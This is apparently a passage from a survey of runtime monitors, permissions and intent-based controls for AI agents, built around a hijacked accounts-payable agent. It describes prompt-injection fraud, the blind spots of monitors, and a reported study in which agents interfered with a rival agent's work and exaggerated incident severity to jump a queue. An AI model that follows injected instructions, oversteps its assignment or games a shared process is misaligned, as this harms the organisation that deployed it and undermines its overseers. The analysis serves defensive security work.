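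The later paper *More Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a monitor able to insert actions, or suppress them without ending the program, can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the program. A monitor that can insert actions could perform the missing purchase-order lookup itself. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For instance, the company's monitor can't prevent an attacker from sending an email, but it can refuse any payment the agent attempts after reading an email from an unknown address.

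### Raising an alert and blocking an action

A monitor that reads finished sessions can't prevent anything in them. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors this way, with each alert sending a session to an analyst, and they note that their recall figures count hijacks identified afterwards. An analyst who reads an alert promptly might persuade the bank to reverse a payment, but a supplier list sent to a stranger is much harder to get back.

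Tests on recorded sessions can count detecting an attack as preventing it. Chennabasappa and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck over stored traces and counted a successful attack as prevented if the judge flagged the trace at any point, so a flag raised after the harmful call would also count. Their reported reduction in successful attacks may therefore include attacks that the judge would have flagged too late to stop.

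To block an action, a monitor needs an enforcement point that the agent can't bypass. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides summarising Schneider's result, takes this requirement from Anderson's reference monitor. AgentSpec intercepts actions inside LangChain, the software that runs the agent's loop. An agent that can run Python code and find a key to the payment service could make a payment from within that code. AgentSpec would intercept the request to run the code but not the payment. Its rules can search the code for suspicious commands, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the code would make this more accurate.

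A gateway in front of the payment service would intercept the payment however the agent made it. But the gateway receives only the payment request, and most of the monitors described above also need the trace or the user's instructions. The agent's software would have to pass these on, and an attacker who controlled that software could send a false trace. A company would do better to have the mailbox and the purchase-order system report their own activity to the gateway.

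### Delay and running cost

A monitor that blocks actions makes the agent wait while it checks each one. The delays differ by a factor of several hundred. The figures below are from 2025, and newer models and hardware may change them. They include two other parts of LlamaFirewall that don't judge the agent's conduct: PromptGuard 2, which scans incoming text for attacks, and CodeShield, which scans the code an agent writes.

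| Check | Measured delay or cost |
|---|---|
| AgentSpec rule | 1.11 ms for a robot agent, 2.83 ms for a coding agent |
| PromptGuard 2 | 19.3 ms or 92.4 ms per 512 tokens (word fragments), depending on model size |
| CodeShield | about 60 ms for a first scan, about 300 ms for a deeper one |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.86 s and 1.49 s in two logged checks |
| MELON | about twice the model fees of an unprotected agent |

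The two AlignmentCheck times are single examples, so they are only a rough guide. At about a second per check, checking ten tool calls would add about ten seconds to a session, whereas ten AgentSpec checks would add less than 0.03 seconds. A ten-second delay hardly matters when an agent is paying an invoice, but it could be annoying when an agent is talking to customers. MELON doubles fees but less than doubles the running time, because the masked run can take place alongside the real one.

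A judge that rereads the trace at every step also needs more compute as the session gets longer. Over ten steps it would read a total of 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps, and over 100 steps, 5,050. AlignmentCheck limits this by cutting the trace to a fixed length, so in a long session the trace may no longer include the earlier actions that would explain the latest one. A smaller model would need less compute, but Chennabasappa and colleagues found that small models flagged so many harmless actions that agents completed far fewer tasks. Even with a large model as the judge, the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 43.1%.

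A monitor can save money by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only where it seems necessary. CodeShield does this in production at Meta, where the first scan settles about 90% of cases. Chennabasappa and colleagues are considering something similar for AlignmentCheck, so that it runs only when the stakes are high. The manufacturing company could apply written rules to every call and use a judge only for payments and outgoing emails.

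Monitors that only raise alerts don't delay the agent, but someone has to read the alerts. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's instructions on Llama 3.3 70B, using artificial traces that included some deliberately confusing harmless ones. They calculated from the results that if 20 in every 1,000 sessions were hijacked, the monitor would flag 233 of the 1,000. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need about 39 hours to review them. If the monitor blocked flagged sessions instead, it would interrupt at least 213 harmless ones.

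## What intent means in intent-aware security

Security writers often say that a monitor checks an agent's intent. They use the word for at least four things: what the user asked for, what the organisation deployed the agent to do, the purpose the agent declares, and the goal the model is actually pursuing. A monitor has different evidence for each, and different people can falsify that evidence.

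In *Agent Intent*, Ernstberger argues that this vagueness makes security products sound stronger than they are. He writes for Kontext, a vendor with its own approach to promote, but buyers can apply his test to any product by asking which kind of intent it verifies, what signal it uses, and where it enforces the result.

### Four meanings of intent

| Meaning | Example from the invoice case | Evidence available to a control | Who could falsify it |
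|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Pay today's supplier invoices" | the user's message | the user, or someone using the user's account |
| Deployment purpose | pay valid invoices for goods the company ordered | policies, role descriptions, the agent's configuration | anyone who can edit those documents |
| Declared purpose | the label "supplier payment" on a tool call | the agent's own statement, perhaps signed | the agent, and so anyone who hijacks it |
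| Actual goal | on Tuesday, to send $9,400 to the attacker's account | the agent's actions and written reasoning | an attacker whose text influences either one |

In *MetaPermit* (2026), intent means the user's request. A language model rates each tool call as directly fulfilling the request, necessary for it, supporting it, or misaligned with it. If a clerk asks the accounts-payable agent to pay the day's invoices, the payment call directly fulfils the request and the purchase-order lookup is necessary for it. Emailing the supplier list to a stranger is misaligned. If the software can't parse the model's answer, it treats the call as high-risk and misaligned.

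A request also needs interpreting. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* separates the user's stated request from a classifier's reading of it. It defines intent by the content of the request rather than "a user's unobservable mental state". The system takes the request only from the authenticated user's message, so text in an email can't become part of it. The user may still ask for something improper, and the classifier may misread an honest request. Ernstberger cites a 2023 study in which people accepted only 32% of a language model's readings of ambiguous English sentences. Newer models may do better, but "tidy up the supplier records" could still mean correcting old entries or deleting them.

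An organisation's documents are harder for an attacker to change than a message or an email. They also let a monitor detect when a user asks an agent to do something outside its purpose. If a clerk asks the accounts-payable agent to plan his holiday and it does, its actions match his request, and only a comparison with the deployment purpose they describe would show that something is wrong. However, the documents can be incomplete or out of date, and an insider who can edit them can change what the monitor accepts.

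Banerjee's scheme relies partly on declared purpose, with each agent stating its task in a form that other software can verify cryptographically. A valid signature proves who signed the declaration and that nobody has altered it since, but the declaration may still be false. On Tuesday, the hijacked agent could declare that it was paying a supplier. The scheme therefore also checks whether the agent's actions so far match the usual pattern for that task, and whether it is asking for more access than the task needs.

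The agent's actual goal is the hardest to establish. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), there is no universally accepted theory of intention for AI agents. The paper proposes a formal definition of intention based on the reasons for which an agent chooses an action, and uses it to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. Ernstberger points out that an agent's written reasoning may look harmless even when the action is unsafe.

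### Purpose-based access control

Database researchers worked on controlling access by purpose long before AI agents existed. In *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, Byun, Bertino and Li (2005) wanted databases to enforce companies' privacy policies. Such policies often specify the purposes for which a company may use a customer's address, such as shipping an order, but not which employees may read it.

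In their design, each piece of data carries intended purposes, which are the uses the policy allows or prohibits. Each request carries an access purpose, which is the reason for reading the data. The purposes form a tree in which "marketing", for example, has "direct marketing" and "third-party marketing" beneath it.

Let *A* be the set of allowed purposes and everything beneath them in the tree. Let *F* be the set of prohibited purposes and everything above or beneath them. The system permits access for purpose *p* if and only if

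*p* ∈ *A* and *p* ∉ *F*.

A prohibition therefore overrides a permission. Suppose a customer allows every use except third-party marketing. A request for "administration" succeeds, but a request for "marketing" fails because it includes third-party marketing. An employee who wants to send the company's own offers has to request "direct marketing".

The system must also determine the true purpose of a request. Byun and colleagues have users state the purpose, then check that the user's role may claim it. For example, a member of the email-marketing team might be able to claim "service update" only if the company has assigned that person to send updates, and only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.

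Byun and Li's *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* compares three ways to determine the purpose of a data request. The system could ask users to state their purpose, but relying on that alone "requires complete trust on the users", so Byun and Li add the role check. A company could instead register each application with one purpose, but a complex application may read the same data for several. Or the system could infer the purpose from the user's role, the data, the application and the time of day, but they warn that this may be difficult to do accurately and efficiently.

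An AI agent is a complex application of this kind, because it may read a supplier's bank details to make a payment or to answer a question. The role check would stop the accounts-payable agent from claiming "marketing" as its purpose, but it wouldn't prevent Tuesday's fraud, because the hijacked agent would claim "supplier payment", which its role allows. The design still depends on identity, since the system has to know who is asking before it can decide which purposes they may claim.

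### Microsoft's intent profile

Copty and colleagues take the purpose from the organisation's documents instead of from the requester. They define three trusted sources. Organisational intent (*O*) covers company policies and legal requirements. Role intent (*R*) covers the responsibilities and limits of the agent's job. Developer intent (*D*) covers the agent's instructions, tools and expected workflows.

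The sources may conflict, so Copty and colleagues rank them *O* ≻ *R* ≻ *D*. A lower source can fill in details that a higher one leaves open, but it can't authorise anything a higher one prohibits. Suppose the developer instructed the accounts-payable agent to pay every invoice on the day it arrives, but company policy requires someone to telephone a supplier before the first payment to a new bank account. The policy takes precedence, so the agent holds that payment until someone has made the call. The user's request isn't a trusted source, because the user may be mistaken or dishonest.

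A language model then extracts an intent profile, *P*, from the three sources. It has five parts, which for the accounts-payable agent might look like this:

| Part of the profile | What it records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | the agent's mission and what counts as success | pay valid supplier invoices correctly and on time |
| Function | the tasks and workflows it may perform | match invoices to orders, pay them, answer suppliers' questions about payments |
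| Tools | which tools it may use, and under what conditions | pay only after finding a matching order, and only up to $10,000 |
| Data | which data it may use, and for what | use bank details only for payments |
| Boundaries | what it must refuse or refer to a person | never split an invoice; refer new bank accounts to the finance department |

The software checks the agent's behaviour against the profile in every interaction, but it needs to extract the profile again only when the agent's configuration or the governing policies change.

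Suppose an agent's session has *T* steps. Let *a*ₜ be the agent's behaviour at step *t*, and *h*ₜ the context at that step. *C*(*a*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *P*) equals 1 if the behaviour is consistent with the profile and 0 if it isn't. The session preserves intent if and only if

*C*(*a*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *P*) = 1 for every *t* from 1 to *T*.

Copty and colleagues call it intent drift when any of an agent's steps is inconsistent. These steps include its answers, plans and changes to its memory as well as its tool calls. An agent that handles 99 invoices properly and pays one improperly has drifted.

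If the context contains only what has happened so far, this condition is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so a monitor that could calculate *C* could enforce it. Ordinary code can calculate *C* for the $10,000 limit. Deciding whether an invoice is "valid" may require a language model, and Copty and colleagues don't assume that any method will always decide this correctly.

Even a perfect calculation of *C* would depend on the documents. Copty and colleagues assume nobody has tampered with the trusted sources, but not that the sources are complete. If no policy mentioned splitting invoices, the profile might not mention it either. The two $9,000 payments that the clerk requested to avoid the approval limit could then count as consistent with the agent's purpose.

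### Four labels for what an agent receives

A monitor may need to act before the agent has done anything. Copty and colleagues therefore also label each interaction, which consists of the user's request and its context, including earlier messages and tool results. Their rule amounts to the following questions, in this order:

1. Does the interaction have an explicit attack objective, such as overriding instructions or bypassing a security control? If so, it is **malicious**.
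2. Is the requested behaviour consistent with the profile? If so, it is **benign**.
3. Is someone deliberately trying to use the agent for something outside its purpose? If so, it is **abusive**.
4. Otherwise, it is **out-of-scope**.

For the accounts-payable agent, a request to pay Monday's $6,200 invoice is benign. A colleague's innocent request to recommend a hotel near a trade fair is out of scope. A request is abusive if an employee falsely describes his private consulting proposal as invoice paperwork to get the agent to write it. Tuesday's email is malicious because it contains hidden text meant to override the agent's instructions.

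The same text can deserve different labels depending on which agent receives it. An agent that analyses security threats may have good reason to study Tuesday's email as an example of prompt injection. Asking it to do so is benign, even though the email contains an attack.

The labels describe what the agent received, so its behaviour has to be judged separately. If the clerk makes an ordinary payment request and the agent pays the invoice twice, the interaction is benign but the agent has drifted. A monitor that reads only incoming requests can't detect that error.

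Some labels also depend on the user's state of mind. If the clerk with the $18,000 invoice knows that splitting it avoids the manager's approval, the request is an attempt to bypass a control, which fits the malicious label. The same request from a new clerk who had never heard of the approval rule would be out-of-scope. The company would want to respond differently to the two clerks, but the classifier might have nothing in the conversation to distinguish them.

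### The classification experiment

Copty and colleagues built a benchmark of 887 samples covering 35 artificial agents to test whether a profile helps a language model choose the right label. For each sample, a program first chose the agent, the action, the correct label and the difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then wrote company policies, an agent configuration and a conversation to match. This order prevented GPT-5.4 from also deciding the labels.

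Copty and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates. Automatic checks of structure and content removed 11, and a Microsoft model, MAI-Thinking-1, rejected another 102 after checking properties such as whether the text fitted its label. A manual review of 100 accepted samples found 98 correctly labelled.

A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then classified every sample under three conditions. In the first, it received only the conversation, including any tool results. In the second, it also received the raw policies and configuration. In the third, it received the conversation and the extracted profile.

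The experiment measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall. For the out-of-scope class, recall is the share of truly out-of-scope samples that the classifier labels out-of-scope. Precision is the share of samples with that label that really belong to the class. If *p* is precision and *r* is recall,

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. A classifier with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, although the ordinary average of the two is 50%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the four classes, so each class counts equally.

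| Information given to the classifier | Macro-F1 | Benign | Out-of-scope | Abusive | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 43% | 60% | 2% | 70% | 41% |
| Conversation and raw documents | 45% | 64% | 8% | 57% | 50% |
| Conversation and intent profile | 79% | 82% | 76% | 86% | 72% |

The profile raised macro-F1 by 34 percentage points over the raw documents. Copty and colleagues repeatedly resampled the agents to test whether a few of them accounted for the gain, and obtained a 95% confidence interval of 29.5 to 39.0 points.

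The largest improvement was on out-of-scope requests. With the profile, the classifier correctly labelled about 177 more of the 239 out-of-scope samples than with the raw documents, and labelled about 134 fewer of them benign.

The improvement on attacks matters less to a company that blocks every request not labelled benign. The share of malicious samples labelled correctly rose by 41.6 points, but most of that gain came from samples the classifier had previously labelled abusive, which the company would have blocked anyway. The share mislabelled as benign fell by only 6.7 points, or about 12 of the 185 malicious samples. For this company, the profile's main benefit would be stopping people who innocently ask the agent to do the wrong job.

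The raw documents helped surprisingly little, given that the profile came from them. Copty and colleagues suggest that the profile helps because it shows explicitly how the agent's purpose, tools and limits relate. The benchmark's construction may also have contributed, because the program labelled each action by relating it to the agent's authorised scope, which a profile sets out conveniently.

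The choice of models may also have biased the results. MAI-Thinking-1 both checked the samples and extracted the profiles. Because a sample was kept only if this model accepted its label, a profile written by the same model might fit the remaining labels unusually well. Copty and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the classifier to avoid using the same model family that wrote the samples, but this doesn't address MAI-Thinking-1's dual role.

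The invented policies were also short text summaries. A real company's rules may be in dozens of policy documents, operating procedures and software settings, some of which contradict each other, so extracting an accurate profile from them would probably be harder. Copty and colleagues acknowledge that their policies were synthetic and that language models wrote and checked the samples. They work for Microsoft, which sells security products, so an independent test on a real company's documents would be more convincing. The paper's separate test on executed agent traces uses an outside benchmark, but it covers only prompt injection, not out-of-scope or abusive requests.

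### The protection experiment

Copty and colleagues also tested whether a profile could change how an agent responds. In input alignment, a language model uses the profile to rewrite or block incoming content before the agent receives it. In hardening, a model adds the profile's limits to the agent's standing instructions.

In this test, GPT-5.6-luna wrote the reply or plan that an agent might produce, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whether it fulfilled the request. No agent carried out any actions. Success meant completely fulfilling a benign request or completely refusing any other request.

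The comparison methods had no profile. DataFilter removes planted instructions from outside text, and the StruQ-style format separates an agent's trusted instructions from untrusted content.

| Protection | Benign | Out-of-scope | Abusive | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 49% | 85% | 44% |
| DataFilter | 90% | 67% | 90% | 66% |
| Input alignment with profile | 91% | 85% | 96% | 66% |
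| StruQ-style format | 97% | 67% | 91% | 64% |
| Hardening with profile | 94% | 77% | 96% | 64% |

Both uses of the profile made the simulated agent less helpful. Out of 100 benign requests, about 9 failed with input alignment and 6 with hardening, compared with 3 with no protection. The profile-based methods did clearly better than the others on out-of-scope requests but only equalled them on malicious ones. More than a third of malicious requests still didn't receive a full refusal. The model that judged the replies agreed with human reviewers in 95 of 100 cases, so differences of a point or two mean little.

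### Fit with a purpose and the agent's actual goal

The main objection to calling these methods intent-aware is that they estimate whether behaviour fits a written purpose rather than identify the agent's goal. The same behaviour can serve more than one goal.

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) studies this problem in hospitals. American privacy rules let a physician open a patient's record for purposes such as treatment or billing. An auditor who observes only the physician's actions can never be sure of the purpose, but can sometimes show that it wasn't permitted.

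In one example, a physician sends a patient's record to a private practice that he owns and which specialises in analysing X-rays. He might want a diagnosis or the fee. If he sent the record before taking the X-ray, the practice had nothing to analyse, so he can't have sent it for a diagnosis. If the X-ray was already in the record, an auditor needs to know more, such as whether the physician could have made the diagnosis without outside help.

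Tschantz and colleagues turn this reasoning into a calculation by modelling the physician's situation as a set of states and actions, with probabilities for what each action leads to. A reward *r*(*q*, *a*) measures how well action *a* in state *q* serves the purpose. The auditor finds the plans with the highest expected total reward and excludes any with redundant actions. If none of the remaining plans could have produced the recorded actions, the physician wasn't acting only for that purpose. If at least one could have, the auditor knows only that the physician may have been acting for that purpose.

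The same reasoning could apply to an agent that pays a supplier three weeks early. If the supplier offers a 2% discount for early payment, the agent may be saving the company money, or it may be following hidden text in the supplier's email. The payment would look the same in both cases. If there is no discount and the company would benefit from keeping the cash, the payment doesn't serve the company's purpose.

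Even then, monitoring wouldn't establish that the agent had another goal. Tschantz and colleagues assume a rational person who chooses the best plan for a purpose, but an AI agent may have misread the due date. Re-running the agent without the hidden text could give better evidence.

Ernstberger concludes that inferred intent isn't a trustworthy basis for security decisions. He recommends enforcing hard limits with fixed rules and using risk scores only for actions the rules leave uncertain. He also wants software to judge whether the next action is safe to allow, without trying to determine whether the user intended it.

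However, a company may not need to know the agent's goal. It wants to stop the agent from emailing the supplier list to a stranger, whether the agent has been hijacked or is confused. Copty and colleagues define drift by observable behaviour, so the objection applies more to the word "intent" than to their method. The objection to the method would be serious if a company used a favourable judgement to give an agent access beyond its permissions.

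Copty and colleagues rule out that use by saying the profile is "not an additional source of authority". If the company has never allowed the accounts-payable agent to run payroll, a profile that mentions payroll doesn't change that. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish checking that an action is relevant to the user's task from granting authority to perform it. Copty and colleagues also expect a real company's access-control settings to contain some of the information about organisational and role intent. A company that removed its permissions would therefore lose one source for building the profile.

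## Cases that permissions or monitors cannot tell apart

A permission check and a behavioural monitor each use some facts about a request to make a decision about it. If either control receives the same facts about two requests, it makes the same decision on both, even if one is an honest payment and the other is fraud.

Let *x*(*s*) be the information that a control receives in situation *s*, and let *f* be its decision rule. For any two situations *a* and *b*,

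if *x*(*a*) = *x*(*b*), then *f*(*x*(*a*)) = *f*(*x*(*b*)).

Computer scientists call two situations, *a* and *b*, indistinguishable to a control if it receives the same information in both. If the company wants to allow *a* and block *b*, the control will get one of them wrong. Changing the rule doesn't help, because the new rule would still receive the same information in both situations. A control that decides partly at random also fails, because it has the same chance of blocking each. The only remedy is to give the control a fact that differs between the two situations.

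Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, list the context that may be needed to judge an agent's action. Deleting the file with ID 13 could be routine cleaning or sabotage, and which it is may depend on the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and their results, its stored memory, the state of outside systems, which information sources have been authenticated, and what each source may access. They argue that a defence needs all of this context to separate the attacks in their examples from legitimate use. For a particular pair of cases, one differing fact can be enough. For example, the rule about accounts on file stops Tuesday's payment to the attacker without any check of the instructions.

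### The same request with a different cause

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there.

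The directory SYSX also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the records.

Someone with proper access to SYSX might have had a good reason to send output to a file there. The operating system would then have received the same kind of request from the same program, because the request did not record whose authority the compiler was using. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who ran it, and "had no way of expressing" which one it intended to use when it opened a file.

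Tymshare added a command that let a program state which of the two authorities it was using. The customer's request would then fail, because the customer had no right to the billing file. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, including authority over things other than files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry permission to use it. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records could not provide one for them.

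*ACLs Don't* (2009) generalises the problem, arguing that access lists can't produce correct decisions when more than two principals interact, because necessary information is lost when one principal passes a message to the next. It traces two common website attacks to this flaw. One is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in.

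On Tuesday, the accounts-payable agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the company's authority, but an outsider's email determines how it uses that authority. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor that runs outside the agent's reach, points out that isolating such an agent limits where its actions can have effects but not what it does with its access. If Tuesday's fraudulent invoice were also for $6,200, every fact the payment service checks would be the same as on Monday.

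Hardy's remedies only partly carry over to agents. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could specify the right authority for each. A language model receives the clerk's request and the supplier's email as one text, so it can't reliably identify which part led to a payment. Capabilities would help more. A payment tool that accepted only references to accounts on file would, like the accounts-on-file rule, stop the attacker but not a dishonest supplier whose account is already on file.

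A monitor that has access to a request's source can sometimes tell the two payments apart. According to Siu and colleagues, it has to identify which input caused the action and where that input came from. Software can often record the source, but it has to infer the cause from the model's behaviour, for instance by rerunning the model without the clerk's request, as MELON does.

Knowing where the account number came from may not be enough, though. If the agent copies it from an emailed invoice on both days, a monitor that blocks payments to account numbers supplied by outsiders would also stop Monday's. The monitor would also need to check the number against the supplier's account on file. Even that check fails if an attacker takes over the supplier's mailbox and sends notice of a new bank account, because an honest supplier that had changed banks could send the same email. The company would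 need to confirm the change outside the mailbox, which it could do by calling a phone number it already had.

### The same behaviour with different authority

Monitors that ignore identity have the opposite problem, because they cannot distinguish between agents that behave the same way. A payroll agent might open the salary file every Friday and send payment instructions to the bank. The marketing department's agent would have no legitimate reason to do this, but if it made the same calls in the same order, a monitor that read only the calls would have to allow both agents or stop both.

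Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested a version of this problem. They wanted to find agents that employees run on company laptops without approval, so their experiment doesn't measure how well a monitor judges an approved agent's actions. They describe a running program *p* by its behaviour, *β*(*p*), and its identities, *ι*(*p*). Behaviour covers such things as which kinds of process it starts and how often it connects to other computers. Identities are the names of products, publishers and remote services. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins when

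*β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) and *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*).

The experiment used 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that weren't complete agents, and nine benign workloads, all repeated five times on one workstation. A typical synthetic agent was a script that kept an encrypted connection to a model provider, contacted it every five seconds, and sent harmless commands to a shell, a program that runs typed commands. The scripts used invalid keys, so no model replied. Three of the benign workloads ran the same scripts as these agents but contacted an ordinary service, such as an index of software packages.

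Canale and Soulis compared their program, Agent Detector, with two rules that used only behaviour. One rule flagged any script interpreter that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The other applied the same test to every program. Agent Detector also tried to identify the remote service and checked whether it was known to provide language models.

| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Twins flagged, of 3 | Other benign workloads flagged, of 6 |
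|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of script interpreters | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are based on what each detector did in the majority of runs. The result for the twins was nearly certain in advance, because Canale and Soulis built them to match the agents on everything the two rules check. The other false alarm is more informative because it came from npm install, a command that developers use every day to download software packages.

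Canale and Soulis say the bench is too small to rank detectors, and Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance. It caught two of the agents in only three of five runs. It scanned seconds after each agent started, when the remote service is easiest to identify, and Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after seeing it fail on this bench. It also depends on recognising the service. In a separate test, an agent reached its model through an unknown relay, and Agent Detector missed the agent in every run while both behavioural rules flagged it.

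A better behavioural detector might also separate real agents from ordinary automation. For example, language models send replies in small pieces, which may give their network traffic a recognisable rhythm. Canale and Soulis didn't test detectors that use such timing, so their results are evidence against two simple rules, not against all behavioural monitors.

### The same request and behaviour with a different wish

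Sometimes an action the user wanted and one she didn't want involve the same identity and the same behaviour. Suppose a clerk tells the accounts-payable agent to "pay the packaging supplier". The supplier has two open invoices, one for $6,200 due today and one for $3,100 due next month, and the agent pays both. The clerk may have wanted to pay both, or only the one due today because the company was short of cash. Either way, she would have typed the same words from the same account, and the agent would have made the same calls.

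Neither a permission check nor a monitor can tell these two cases apart, even if the monitor reads the whole trace and never makes a mistake. The cases differ only in what the clerk wanted but didn't say. Comparing the payments with the agent's deployment purpose doesn't help, because both invoices are valid.

The agent can get the missing fact by asking the clerk. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant whose user tells it to find a healthy recipe and order the ingredients. It finds several recipes and asks which one the user prefers before ordering anything. The accounts-payable agent could ask a similar question, but the question would have to mention the point in doubt. The clerk would answer yes to "Shall I pay the supplier?" in both cases, but her answers would differ if the agent asked whether to include the $3,100 that isn't due until next month.

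The same principle also limits the agent's decision about when to ask the user. Shi and colleagues propose dividing the trust in an agent's information and plan by the potential destructiveness of the action. The agent acts alone if the ratio is high, asks the user to confirm if it is intermediate, and is blocked if it is low. The clerk's two possible wishes would give the same ratio, so the agent would ask in both cases or in neither.

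An agent that confirmed every payment would catch the misunderstanding, but the clerk would soon tire of the prompts. It would do better to ask only when the records allow more than one reasonable reading of the request, for example when there are two open invoices. The agent would still miss any wish that it could not infer from the request or the records.

### Ten failures and what each control can do

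The table applies this reasoning to ten failures. It shows what each control can do about each failure with the information it normally receives, and where one more fact would change the verdict.

| Failure | Identity-based access control | Behavioural monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Weak: a copied token passes the same check as the original, unless its use also requires a key the thief lacks | Partial: the thief may connect from a new place or make unusual requests |
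| Impersonated agent | Strong if every message carries proof of its sender; weak if agents take each other's word | Partial: a forged message may lead to unusual actions, but a plausible one may not |
| Unregistered agent | Strong if services require an agent's own credential; weak if the agent uses an employee's login | Weak without identities, because ordinary software can behave the same way |
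| Hijacked agent | Can't detect the hijack, but limits the damage | Partial: needs the source of the instructions or a visible departure from the task |
| User who misuses the agent | Strong against a user who borrows the agent's rights, if it checks the user's rights too; weak if the user already has those rights | Partial: needs the agent's deployment purpose, because the action matches the request |
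| Error with excess permissions | Weak until someone tightens the permissions | Partial: catches errors that break a written rule or look unusual |
| Slow leakage in small steps | Weak: every step is permitted | Weak unless it keeps records across sessions |
| One irreversible act | Strong if the act is forbidden or needs approval; otherwise none | Partial: must block the call before it runs, perhaps with no earlier warning sign |
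| Several agents that jointly exceed a limit | Weak if it counts each agent separately; strong if it checks a shared total | Weak if it watches each agent separately |
| Attribution afterwards | Strong on who acted, if each agent has its own identity; weak on why | Strong on what happened; can't establish who was responsible without identities |

#### Credentials, messages and logins

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists among its threats an attacker who steals a bearer token and uses it from a different context. A service can make a copied token useless on its own by requiring each request to carry a fresh signature made with a private key that never leaves the agent's machine. An attacker who controls the machine can still use the key there, and then only the requests might reveal the theft.

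Proof of identity is a better defence against impersonation, but it doesn't show that a message is true. According to *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), a compromised agent with few rights may forge a message that a more powerful agent accepts and acts on. Signed messages would stop the compromised agent from posing as the finance manager's agent, but it could still send a signed message under its own name falsely claiming that the finance manager had approved a payment. The receiving agent would need to check the approval in a system that the sender can't change.

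Canale and Soulis note that agents on laptops act with their user's privileges, so an employee's unregistered agent can log in to the payment service as that employee and may not need to pose as anyone else.

#### Users who borrow an agent's rights

Hardy's culprit was an ordinary customer of the compiler, so his case is closer to user misuse than to prompt injection. Agents can be misused in the same way. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who is allowed to open her own calendar but not a coworker's. If the agent can open both and the calendar service checks only the agent's identity, she can read her coworker's appointments by asking the agent. The service would refuse the request if it also checked the user's identity.

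This extra check does not stop users who stay within their own rights. For example, a clerk who may himself make payments of up to $10,000 could have the agent split the $18,000 invoice into payments within that limit. A monitor with a rule against splitting invoices could catch him.

#### Permissions wider than the assignment

In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested what agents do with permissions that go beyond their assigned work. Two agents shared a simulated system for releasing software. Each had a written assignment to one release, but their permissions let either agent cancel or restart the other's. There was no attacker, and nobody told the agents to interfere with each other.

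Kanchi kept the permissions fixed and varied how the system presented the choice. When the list of possible actions left out interfering with the other agent's release, none of three models interfered in 52 runs of each condition, although they still had the tool to do so. In another condition, the list included interference and stated what it would achieve, and the reward depended on beating the other agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs of that condition. How often agents misuse excess permissions therefore depends heavily on the model and on how the software presents the options.

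In a second simulation, Kanchi gave two agents a security incident each to resolve and tested two defences, a fixed check of each action against the assignments and a language-model judge. Both blocked every attempt to tamper with the other agent's incident. But an agent could also delay its rival by exaggerating the severity of its own incident, which moved that incident ahead in the queue, and neither defence detected this. Agents had permission to raise the severity of their own incidents, and an exaggerated increase looks the same as an honest one unless the defence has access to the incident's true severity.

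#### Small steps, single acts and shared limits

Suppose a hijacked agent hides three entries from the confidential supplier list in each of its routine emails. After 100 emails it has leaked 300 entries, though no single email looks unusual. A monitor that starts afresh with every session may never have enough evidence to act. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks which build up across sessions. Chu classified the papers alone, and the search excluded most vendor reports, so the survey may have missed such a test. Good results on the surveyed benchmarks are little evidence that a monitor can catch slow leakage.

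An irreversible act is difficult for a monitor because there may be only one step to judge. Shi and colleagues point out that a command to list the files in a directory looks harmless but may come just before a command to delete them all. In Schneider's analysis, a monitor can't use future steps to make its decision, so it can reasonably allow the listing and then has one chance to stop the deletion. A permission that requires a person to approve every deletion works without predicting what the agent will do next.

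When agents share a limit, every separate check can be correct even though the total exceeds the limit. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives the example of two agents that each spend 6 from a joint budget of 10. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) reports simulations in which all the agents kept to their individual limits but together overspent in each of 300 runs.

#### Working out who was responsible

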